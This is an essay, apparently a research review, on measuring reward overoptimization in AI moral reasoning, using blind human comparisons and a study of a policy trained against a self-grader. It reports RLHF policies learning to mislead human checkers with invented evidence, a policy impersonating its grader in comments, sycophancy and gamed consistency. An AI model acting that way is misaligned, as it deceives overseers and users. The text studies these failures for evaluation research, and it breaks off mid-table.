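The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports each model's result on it as the correlation between the model's overall scores and the experts' average. The dataset's creators estimate that even an ideal model would reach only about 0.85, because the ratings are noisy. If the noise is unrelated to quality, a ceiling of 0.85 means about 28% of the variation in the experts' ratings is noise (1 − 0.85²). These raters had a detailed rubric and plenty of time, so a panel hired for an afternoon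 would probably give noisier ratings.

### A grader trained on the experts' ratings

Experts are slow, so a model that predicts their ratings would be useful. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train one from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The model is prompted for a single digit from 0 to 9, and the grade is the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Training shifted those probabilities toward the expert's rating. On critiques kept out of training, the trained model closed about half of the gap in ranking accuracy between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

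Most of the gain came from very weak critiques, those the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. This table covers one of the five test sets.

| Very weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the grader gave nearly top marks to about 17 of the 58 worthless critiques by models (29%) and about 4 of the 42 by people (10%). It may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. But the gap can't be attributed entirely to style, because the critiques also reached the dataset in different ways. Cooper and colleagues had used language-model judges to pick out model-written critiques, including some that the judges wrongly rated highly, so this group contains more texts that fool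 language models than a random sample would. The researchers consider that selection fairly weak, and nobody had selected the texts to fool Qwen in particular.

The researchers then reworded the critiques. The trained grader kept its advantage over the original on the reworded versions, so it hadn't simply memorized the wording of its training data. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained grader doing worse than the original on two of the five test sets. The researchers tried longer training on only one set, where the grader had already done better than the original, and its error rate fell further.

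A grader can pass the rewording test and still fail to judge the argument. The *original* Qwen's scores also hardly changed when critiques were reworded, yet it gave nearly full marks to 29% of the worthless model-written ones, so rewording did not remove whatever misled it. Rewording would not expose a hollow rebuttal either, because a paraphrase of "this objection is serious and deserves our full respect" is just as empty.

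The researchers say the next step is to train a policy against such a grader, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. So far, the grader has been tested only on texts that no policy wrote to score well with it. If a policy did learn to score well, human experts would still have to judge its texts.

### Setting up a blind comparison

Suppose a developer has essays on 200 family dilemmas from two checkpoints, one early and one late. Each rater reads both essays on a dilemma and chooses the one that gives better reasons for its recommendation. Choosing between two essays is easier than scoring each one, since raters needn't agree on what counts as a 7. The developer randomizes the order, in case people favor whichever essay they read first. Raters don't know the grader's scores or which checkpoint wrote each essay, and the developer mixes in pairs from other checkpoints so that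 a rater who notices two styles can't sort the essays into early and late.

Removing the labels may not be enough to blind raters. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave people two unlabeled texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. About 93% of one group and 90% of another recognized the AI's text, and their ratings tended to follow what they already thought of AI's ability to reason. Cooper and colleagues admit that their raters, too, could often tell when a model had written a critique.

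Beliefs about who wrote a text change how people rate it. In an experiment in *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read advice that ChatGPT had written, but half were told that another online worker had written it. The half who knew the truth rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. Comparing checkpoints of the same policy avoids part of this problem, because a general dislike of AI should count against both essays. But late essays may sound more like a machine than early ones. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants judged the quality of moral passages before learning that a computer had written some of them. A developer could similarly collect all the preferences before asking raters to guess which essays came from later in training. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

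Length and style are harder to hide. The developer can choose pairs of similar length, or have an editor rewrite both essays in the same plain style. But if late essays are worse because they are long, comparing only pairs of similar length conceals the damage, and an editor may unintentionally repair a muddled argument. Ideally, the developer would have different raters judge the originals and the rewritten versions. Ratings of the originals show which essays people prefer to read, and ratings of the rewritten versions show which arguments they prefer. If raters favor the late originals but have no preference between the rewritten versions, training has probably improved the prose without changing the reasoning.

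Some pairs should appear twice, with the order reversed and enough time in between for raters to forget them. Suppose that a rater picks the better essay with probability q each time, independently. The two answers then match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 62.5% for q = 0.75. A developer who sees 62.5% of the repeated answers match can work backwards to an accuracy of 75%. This detects only random errors, however. A rater who always picks the more confident essay will match every time.

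The raters should not be the people who wrote the rubric. Someone who wrote the criterion "addresses an objection" will look for objections and will tend to overlook whatever the rubric omits. As with any other grader, the developer should write down the analysis in advance, which here includes the number of comparisons and the rules for excluding careless answers. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to keep collecting ratings until the raters favor the late essays.

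### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the late essay really is better in 70% of pairs, and raters recognize the better essay 75% of the time, whichever it is. They choose the late essay when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong:

$$0.70 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

So the true 70% appears as 60%. Random errors always pull the result toward 50%, since a rater who guesses picks each essay half the time.

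This makes the difference much harder to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of comparisons needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{4\,(p-0.5)^2}$$

where p is the share of choices that favor the late essay. With perfect raters, p = 0.70 and n is about 49. With raters who are right 75% of the time, p = 0.60 and n is about 196. The errors halve the distance from 50%, and halving the distance quadruples the number of comparisons.

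| Raters recognize the better essay | Share of choices for the late essay | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 70% | 49 |
| 90% | 66% | 77 |
| 75% | 60% | 196 |
| 60% | 54% | 1,226 |

If each comparison takes 20 minutes, 196 comparisons take about 65 hours, or one long working day for each of ten philosophers. If the raters were only 60% accurate, the work would take more than 400 hours. It is therefore worth paying for careful raters and for the extra time they need to be careful.

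The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If four raters judge each of 49 pairs, the developer has 196 answers, but all four raters will prefer an unusually good late essay. If answers about the same pair correlate at 0.2, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many answers, or 314. Using a new dilemma for every comparison avoids this, but then the developer can't learn how far raters agree. A reasonable compromise is to have a second rater judge a quarter of the pairs.

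When nobody has the correct answers, a rater can be considered "right" if their quick choice matches the one they would make after longer thought and discussion. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having some raters go back over a sample of pairs at leisure. Under this definition, raters from different moral traditions can all be right while choosing different essays. If Kantians prefer the late essays 70% of the time and utilitarians prefer the early ones 70% of the time, an evenly split panel will prefer the late essays 50% of the time, the same as if nothing had changed. To detect this, the developer has to analyze the traditions separately, and each group then needs its own 196 comparisons.

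### What blind studies of moral writing have found

Several teams have asked people to judge moral or philosophical texts without telling them the source. These studies all compared human writing with a model's, and none compared checkpoints of a policy trained to maximize a grader's score. They therefore provide no direct evidence of overoptimization, but they do show how blind ratings work in practice.

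*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) is the study closest to the care-home case. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them too. To keep style from deciding the comparison, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They used only columns published after GPT-4's release, so that the answers couldn't have been in its training data.

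When people rated single pieces of advice, they found the two sources about equally useful. When people had to choose between them, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Members of the public chose it 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%.

The last figure has attracted attention because the panel were experts, but only 17 took part, and only 11 of those made direct choices. The confidence interval for the preference for GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%, so the study would probably have missed a clear preference for either source. The experts were also asked which advice was more *useful*, and a reader can find advice useful because it is kind and practical, even if it is poorly argued. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah himself attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If he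 is right, similar ratings from a panel would be weak evidence of good moral reasoning.

A second experiment, with 642 people, measured the effect of hiding the source. GPT-4's advice won 53.7% of choices when people didn't know who had written it and 46.8% when they did. The 7-point difference is nearly as large as the 10-point effect in the calculation above, so if raters learned the source, that could create or erase a result of that size.

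Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (*A moral Turing test*, *PLOS One*, 2026) looked more closely at what people believe about the source. They asked people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family for yes-or-no judgments with short justifications on 60 scenarios, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Another 153 people then guessed who had written each answer and reported whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were correct 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

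In the most wrenching scenarios, people agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. Yet they agreed less with answers they *believed* a machine had written, whoever wrote them. Suspicion of AI may lower agreement, or people may assume that a machine wrote the answers they dislike. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but *Me vs. the machine?* can, because it assigned the labels at random. Garcia and colleagues also paid participants for correct guesses, which encouraged them to look for signs of a machine while they judged the content. A study of checkpoints should avoid this incentive. Participants relied on signs such as length, typing errors and first-person pronouns, which training against a grader could easily change.

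Asking about separate qualities can reveal more than asking for an overall preference. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 120 judges from university debate teams blindly rate Chinese competitive debates by people and by models. The judges found the values in GPT-5.4's debates slightly clearer than those in the human ones (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7). But when asked which of two debates on the same topic, one human and one by a model, kept to a focused core of values, they picked the human debate 74% of the time. The researchers counted an average of 4.9 out of ten basic values, such as security and tradition, in the human debates and 5.4 to 5.6 in the models' debates. The models also spread their emphasis over more values within a single speech.

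This is close to the difference between naming considerations and weighing them, which a single overall score could hide. Li and colleagues caution that a wider spread of values isn't necessarily worse. The blinding was probably imperfect too. The judges rated the human debates as much more human-sounding (6.42, against 5.09 for the best model), so some may have guessed the source before judging the focus.

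In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), philosophy scholars and students rated unlabeled answers to philosophical questions every year from 2023 to 2025, some written by 11 philosophers with doctorates and some by an OpenAI model.

| Year | Model | Model's average (out of 5) | Philosophers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
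| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model was ahead of the philosophers on all six of the study's criteria, by the most on coherence and the least on originality. The study's design doesn't show how a developer's checkpoints would score over time with human raters in place of the grader. The model changed every year and the raters submitted new questions, so the scores come from different tests. The philosophers' average also rose by almost half a point, although they were the same 11 people, perhaps because the questions became easier or the raters more generous. Comparing the model with the philosophers in the same year partly corrects for this, and the model still gained about one point on them.

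The panel was also small. It began with 16 people, several of them undergraduates, and some dropped out. Each philosopher answered one question a year, while the model answered them all. The paper does not report how much the raters agreed or any significance tests, and it describes the data analysis as ongoing.

The raters had also designed the rubric, and in interviews they grew more critical of AI's philosophical ability while their scores for it rose. One said that AI never questions the framework it is given. Meng and colleagues suggest that the rubric failed to capture what the raters cared about. Alternatively, prejudice may have affected the interviews but not the blind scores. A blind overall verdict without the rubric, from raters who hadn't helped write it, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

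Results of the AI Philosophy Competition are due at the end of January 2027. Their relevance to gaming will depend on whether the judges knew how the entries were produced and whether anyone had optimized the entries against a grader.

### People can be gamed too

The obvious objection to re-rating by humans is that they are graders too, and a policy can exploit their errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with programming problems and questions about long passages, both of which have correct answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on rewards based on human preferences.) After training, the policies were no better at the tasks, but people who had between 3 and 10 minutes to check an answer were more likely to believe it. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for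 the passages and 18% for the programs. The policies had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

The models in that experiment are old, but newer studies suggest the same. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader tried to influence their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers. It had been told to persuade, whereas the policies in the 2024 study learned to mislead without that instruction.

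People also give credit for evidence that doesn't exist. In the experiment by Cun and colleagues, the AI's text cited made-up studies, and participants who preferred that text praised its concrete evidence.

Errors of this kind do more damage than the random ones in the table above, because they needn't pull the result toward 50%. Suppose the late essay is better in only 30% of pairs. Raters recognize this 90% of the time when it is, but when the early essay is better, the late one's polish fools them half the time. The share of choices for the late essay is then

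$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.62$$

A developer who assumed that raters were right 75% of the time would conclude from this 62% that the late essays were better in 74% of pairs. That conclusion would be wrong, and collecting more comparisons would make it look more certain.

Keeping the philosophers' ratings out of the reward gives some protection. But language models learn from human writing and preferences, so the model graders and the philosophers may well share a bias toward confident, courteous prose.

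Wen and colleagues could measure how often people were fooled because they had an answer key. Moral essays have none, but a developer can measure part of this by planting faults. An editor inserts a contradiction, a false claim about dementia, or a conclusion that doesn't follow into early and late essays, and raters mark any faults they find. If they catch 80% of the planted faults in early essays and 50% in late ones, the late style makes faults harder to see, and the developer should distrust a preference for it. This test works across moral traditions as long as everyone agrees that the planted fault is a fault.

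The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. The people in the 2024 study had at most 10 minutes, while rating a critique in the philosophy dataset sometimes took more than 30, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. Some evidence suggests that the extra time helps. In the test with 52 critiques, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and their difference from the group's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the best language-model graders' scores while revising, but they seemed to help much less than rechecking did.

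Another remedy is to show raters the case against each essay. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a passage that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

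For the care-home essay, a critic could point out that "even so, once we take every consideration into account" gives no reason for putting the father's safety before the promise. Raters who had skimmed past that sentence would probably then see the problem. The two essays in a pair need equally skilled critics, or the raters will give a lower rating to the one with the better critic.

Debate may work less well in ethics. The models in the 2024 experiment could settle a dispute by quoting the passage, but no such text exists for a question like what a promise requires. Some arguments are also so tangled that an honest critic knows something is wrong but can't show a rater where. Cooper and colleagues think this problem is at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included clarity among their seven scores partly to address it.

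Specialist raters are the remaining option, but the evidence for them is limited. The academics and clergy in the Ethicist study chose GPT-4's advice about as often as everyone else did, but there were too few of them to prove much. In the experiment by Cun and colleagues, people who were first taught logical reasoning gave reasons more closely tied to the argument, while the others wrote more about wording and personal feelings. But both groups recognized the AI's text almost every time and gave it nearly the same average score.

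Experts probably help most with faults that fall within their own field. A nurse who works with dementia patients would notice a false claim about how the illness progresses that a philosopher might miss, while a philosopher is more likely to notice that an essay has answered an easier objection than the one it raised. A panel could divide the work, with each rater checking the claims they know about before anyone chooses between the essays.

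## A model trained by reward to argue about moral dilemmas

None of the blind studies of moral writing followed a policy through training against a grader, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a policy. They rewarded a small language model for arguing well about moral dilemmas and then tested its moral judgment. Training clearly changed how the model argued but did not improve its judgment. It is harder to tell whether the arguments got better or worse, because only the policy itself graded them.

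### Dilemmas with no compromise

The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, extracted 185 dilemmas and translated each one into logic as a premise and two duties. A logic solver then checked whether the premise was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together, which left 156 dilemmas.

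In the care-home case, the premise would be that the father isn't safe at home. The daughter's promise requires him to stay there, and her duty to protect him requires him to live somewhere safe. She can fulfill either duty but not both. The researchers wanted the duties to conflict in this way so that the policy couldn't earn rewards with an easy compromise.

The solver checks only the translation of the story, so it can't detect a false premise. For example, if a live-in carer would make the home safe, the premise is false and the dilemma disappears. Translations can also contain simpler errors. The extraction prompt includes a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child, which would fail the researchers' own check because its premise that the man stole the bread is incompatible with the duty not to steal it. The logic also can't express that one duty outweighs another,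 so the grader has to make that judgment.

Each prompt contained a dilemma and an instruction for the policy to resolve it strictly through one of five frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. Pairing each of the 156 dilemmas with each framework produced 780 prompts.

### Eight arguments in a tournament

The policy, Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion parameters), wrote eight arguments for each prompt. The same model, acting as grader, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. It considered the 15 dimensions of the Wachsmuth taxonomy and gave four verdicts, on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. Only the overall verdict affected the reward. If the winner changed when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

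The researchers turned these results into a strength s for each argument, using a model in which

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1$$

The parameter ν leaves room for ties. If ν is 1.5, two equally strong arguments each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The researchers then subtracted a length penalty and compared each argument with the other seven:

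$$r_i = s_i - 0.3\,\frac{\text{length}_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight arguments' lengths, and A determines how strongly training reinforces an argument.

The eight values of A always add up to zero. An argument earns a reward only by beating others from the same checkpoint, so the average reward stays the same however much the arguments improve. No proxy score climbs from 60 to 85, so there is no curve to compare with a reference grader's. Evidence of overoptimization has to come from what the grader rewarded within each group of eight, how the arguments changed, and how the policy performed on other tests.

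The length penalty has a similar limitation. If all eight arguments in a group grow by 300 words, none is penalized relative to the others. Arguments grew from 780 words to 1,078 during training, even though the reward after the penalty hardly favored longer arguments within a group.

The policy also reasoned privately before each answer. In the main run, the researchers applied the reward only to the visible answer, but the private reasoning still shrank from 392 words to 265.

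### What the grader's validation left open

Before relying on the grader, the team tested it on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowdworkers had rated. They also tested Gemma 4 31B, which never supplied rewards. They called a pair resolved if a grader chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented.

| | Small grader (used in training) | Large grader |
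|---|---|---|
| Pairs resolved | 66.5% | 89.3% |
| Resolved pairs where it chose the one people preferred | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| The same, where people had little preference | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| The same, where people had a strong preference | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The two graders look almost equally accurate on the pairs they resolved. Across all pairs, the small grader consistently chose the argument that people preferred about 52% of the time, and the large one about 72%. Only the large grader was compared with expert ratings. It agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but this is weak evidence about the small grader, which did the training.

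On the human-written arguments, the small grader's overall verdict matched its rhetoric verdict most often (93.7% of decided pairs) and its logic verdict least often (82.4%). Its rhetoric verdict also predicted people's preferences least accurately. From these results alone, a developer would expect the policy to learn empty rhetoric.

When the researchers examined 144 groups of the policy's own arguments, the order was different. The overall reward correlated at 0.94 with the dialectic verdict, 0.68 with logic and only 0.53 with rhetoric, so the validation had identified the wrong dimension. But the grader produced all of these verdicts, so the 0.94 correlation shows only that it tended to reward arguments it also rated as dialectically strong. It could still have rated hollow rebuttals as good dialectic in every group.

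Training also changed the grader, because it shared its parameters with the policy. On human-written pairs that it resolved both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 82%. But the share of pairs it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

Even a fixed grader can become less accurate on a policy's outputs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a language-model grader's verdicts on mathematics problems matched the known correct answers less and less often as training went on. The reward rose while the policy's accuracy fell. Among other tricks, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader. A test of the grader on human-written solutions would not have included such comments.

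### From "because" to "must"

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured 101 features of the text, including headings, sentence length and particular kinds of words, to see what training had changed. The policy saw each prompt twice, about 24 training steps apart, so they could compare its early and late answers to the same 753 prompts. Fifty-eight of the features shifted in the same direction in all three training runs.

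| Change in the main run, by framework | "must", "should" | "because" | "though", "although" | "even if", "no matter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | +24% | −29% | −11% | −42% |
| Utilitarianism | +34% | −22% | −39% | −30% |
| Virtue ethics | +36% | −24% | −14% | −30% |
| Care ethics | +49% | −26% | −24% | −50% |
| Social contract theory | +39% | −2% | −36% | −33% |

In one pair of answers about state execution, the early answer gives a reason when it says that a person has unconditional worth *because* they are a rational agent. The late answer instead states what kind of argument is coming, saying that we *must* "move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". The researchers chose this single example, and an essay can give reasons without the word "because".

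The use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation overall, but by only 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for answer length. Much of the rise therefore came with longer answers. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one, so the researchers describe the new style as decisive but not dogmatic.

To link these changes to the reward, they checked whether arguments with more of a feature earned more reward within each group of eight. Half of the 58 features had a significant association with reward, and 82% of those shifted in the rewarded direction. "Must" and "should" had the strongest positive association. An argument that used these words one standard deviation more than its group's average earned about 0.12 standard deviations more reward. This preference is weak and explains only about 1% of the differences in reward,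 but training applies it thousands of times.

The match between what the grader rewarded and how the writing changed is good evidence that the grader selected the style. It doesn't show that the words raised the scores, because arguments with more "must" may also have had clearer conclusions. Separating the two explanations would take an editing test. Some changes had other causes, such as the spread of bullet points, which the reward slightly disfavored.

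### Tests of moral judgment

The team then gave the policy three tests it hadn't trained on. One, MoralChoice, presents short scenarios with two possible actions, and the researchers checked whether swapping the order of the actions changed the policy's verdict.

The second test, from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. A model shows *moral sycophancy* if it tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. Separate scores record whether a reply is indirect and whether it accepts the narrator's framing without questioning it.

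For the third test, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) collected 709 fables in *MORABLES* and asked models to pick each one's moral from five options. In one fable, a crane removes a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that keeping her head is reward enough. The correct option is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
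| MoralChoice | Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| *ELEPHANT* | Indirect replies | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| *ELEPHANT* | Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| *ELEPHANT* | Accepts the narrator's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| *MORABLES* | Picks the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became more direct and more consistent, but it sided with both narrators about as often as before, questioned their framing less, and scored slightly lower on understanding fables. The drop on fables (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8 points) is larger than sampling of the fables would explain.

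The model under test graded its own replies for indirectness and framing, so the scores before and after training come from different graders, and the trained grader might simply flag framing more readily. To check this, the researchers used a fixed grader, Gemma 4 31B, to score both sets of replies. On its scores, indirect replies fell from 11.2% to 0.6% and acceptance of the framing rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. Both changes are in the same direction as in the self-graded scores, so grader drift doesn't explain them.

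The large grader flagged ten times as many of the original replies for framing as the small one did. It also flagged 97% of the replies that the small one flagged, so the two seem to differ mainly in how much acceptance they allow before flagging a reply. The researchers rightly rely only on the direction of the change, not on the flag rates themselves.

It's also unclear how much acceptance is too much. In Cheng and colleagues' data, people's replies to general advice questions accepted the framing 60% of the time. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a model write replies that reached a well-supported conclusion in five styles, and *ELEPHANT*'s framing scorer flagged between 70% and 96% of them. The scorer detects whether a reply accepts the framing but can't determine whether it should have. For example, a daughter who writes that her father is no longer safe at home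 may be describing the facts correctly.

Measuring moral sycophancy requires no language-model grader, but the test assumes that one side is at fault. It allows only two verdicts, so a reader who thinks neither party did wrong has to clear both. In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that using only the faithful ones cut measured sycophancy by 13 points. These flaws affect both checkpoints, so they cast more doubt on the level of about 45% than on the finding that it hardly changed between them.

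The fables come closest to having correct answers, but they mostly test interpretation. A reader can see that the crane's story warns against serving the wicked and still think one should help a wolf in pain. Marcuzzo and colleagues also replaced some morals that reflected outdated values, and their annotators found some fables ambiguous. Lower accuracy suggests that the policy reads moral stories less well, but it is only indirect evidence about its arguments.

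### Two variations on the training run

The researchers repeated the training with one change at a time. In the "unmasked" run, the reward also shaped the private reasoning. In the "synthetic" run, the dilemmas came from a language model instead of novels.

The unmasked and synthetic runs flipped their MoralChoice verdicts about as rarely as the main run did. They showed more moral sycophancy, by 3.7 points in the unmasked run and 4.6 in the synthetic one. The synthetic run also showed most of the new style almost as strongly as the main run, so the policy probably didn't learn its use of "must" from Victor Hugo's writing.

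In the unmasked run, where the reward could shape the reasoning, the style changed less and the policy recovered about 2 of the 3 points lost on the fables. But it accepted the narrator's framing even more often than in the main run, by 5.8 points on its own scoring and 6.6 on the large grader's.

Each version ran only once. The confidence intervals cover variation among test items but not between random seeds, so a 4-point gap between two runs could be luck. The shared pattern is more convincing, since consistency rose in all three runs and sycophancy did not fall noticeably in any of them.

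### Consistency can be optimized too

Consistency is an attractive measure when there are no agreed correct answers. As *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) points out, Kantian universalizability, the stable preferences consequentialists assume, and the integrity virtue ethicists value all require that moral commitments not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. On any of these views, a judge whose verdict depends on the order of the options has made a mistake.

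But a judge can avoid that mistake without judging well. Suppose a policy leans toward one action in each scenario and chooses it with probability p, whatever the order. Its two verdicts then differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is 14.4% for p = 0.922 and 6.6% for p = 0.966. A policy could therefore halve its flips just by choosing its usual answer to each dilemma slightly more often, even if all of those answers were wrong. Real flips also come from a preference for whichever option is listed first or last, so the calculation shows only that this change would be enough to produce such a drop.

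De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also raised consistency without training the model, by putting four randomly chosen examples in its prompt. Flips in the ambiguous scenarios fell to 4.3%, lower than after training. But the model now accepted the narrator's framing in 81.4% of posts and labeled 103 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable. Someone comparing only flips in the ambiguous scenarios would have chosen this version over the trained one.

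The training reward in their study didn't target consistent verdicts, and results can be much worse when a reward does. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. On one of three problem sets, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

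Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, but no such set exists for moral dilemmas. A developer might notice if the model produced random text, but would be less likely to notice if it gave every daughter the same well-written advice about promises.

Collapse isn't inevitable, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats when such training works as an open question. The model's prior knowledge seems to matter. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), rewards derived from a model's own outputs helped Qwen models in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, but did not help Llama models. The equivalent condition in ethics would be that the model's most common verdict is usually good, which nobody can check directly.

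*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that favoring both sides of a conflict requires inconsistent moral judgments, so the sycophancy score also tests consistency. The trained policy became more consistent when the options swapped places, but not when the narrator switched sides. The second kind of consistency is harder to achieve because the policy has to recognize the same conflict in a different story.

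This harder test can also be gamed, because it counts only the pairs in which a model clears both narrators, so a policy that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. *ELEPHANT*'s other three scores can also mislead. When Pulipaka and colleagues told a model to be cold and to challenge the user's premises, it scored close to the ideal on all three, but 56.5% of those replies failed a separate check of whether they responded properly to what the user had shared.

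### Whether the policy gamed its grader

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, but they describe the change as a single style of writing rather than a collection of separate tricks. Across all five frameworks, 86% of the features moved in the same direction. This is evidence against a few isolated bugs in the grader, but it doesn't rule out gaming, because a single style can also earn more credit than it deserves.

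The uniformity may be slight evidence of gaming. If the policy were getting better at each framework, one might expect the five kinds of essay to improve in different ways. The use of "must" and "should" rose most under care ethics, even though care ethicists tend to put relationships before rules. Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand under the Kantian prompts, but this is only weak evidence because a good Kantian essay can avoid jargon.

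However, the prompt asked for a "clear, principled, and justified recommendation", so a policy that learned to say what someone should do was partly following instructions. Philosophers disagree about how firm such advice should be, and many of them may favor the firm advice that the grader rewarded. The loss of "because" and "even if" is harder to defend on these grounds, since the prompt also asked for justification.

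The test results don't settle the question either, because they measure judgment, whereas training rewarded argument. The researchers assume that arguing well leads to judging well. If that assumption is false, the arguments could have improved while every score in the table stayed the same or fell.

The training task could also explain some of the damage, because each prompt required the policy to reason strictly within one framework. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), constraining models to a single framework lowered their accuracy on moral judgments by 7 percentage points, and weighing several frameworks worked better. After being trained to reason within a single framework for 48 steps, the policy might have kept reasoning this way on the fables, even with a perfect grader.

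The researchers suggest that the policy accepts the prompt's framing because a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts will reach them from the nearest available premise, but they haven't tested this. As before, there is another possible explanation. The solver had removed the cases with a way out, so questioning the premise was pointless in the dilemmas that remained. A policy trained on them may be less likely to ask the daughter whether she has considered a live-in carer. That would be a real fault in an adviser, but it would come from the choice of dilemmas, not an error by the grader.

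The study therefore gives good evidence that the grader's rewards pushed the model toward a style, and that this style didn't come with better judgment. It gives much weaker evidence that the grader overrated the model's arguments, which must be true for the model to have gamed the grader.

### What an outside judgment would have added

Most of the missing evidence would have taken little compute to collect. The researchers already had Gemma 4 31B and early and late answers to 753 prompts. Having the model compare one early and one late argument for each prompt, in both orders, would have taken 1,506 comparisons, while training used about 86,000. In place of the missing score curve, the results would have shown directly whether a grader outside the training loop preferred the later arguments. A model from another company would have been better, because the two Gemma models may favor the same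 kinds of arguments.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new style comes from a model grading itself or from rewarding argument quality in general. They could have tested this with another run in which a fixed grader supplied the rewards. If a policy trained that way also drifted toward "must", self-grading would not be the cause.

Blind ratings by philosophers would have helped most. This study is unusually well suited to them because each essay argues from an assigned framework, so a rater who isn't a utilitarian can still judge whether an essay is a good utilitarian argument. That removes one of the main reasons experts disagree. About 200 comparisons would be enough to detect a 60% preference, and raters could judge both the original arguments and versions rewritten in one plain style.

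| Raters' preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Late arguments, in both versions | The reasoning improved, and the benchmarks didn't measure it |
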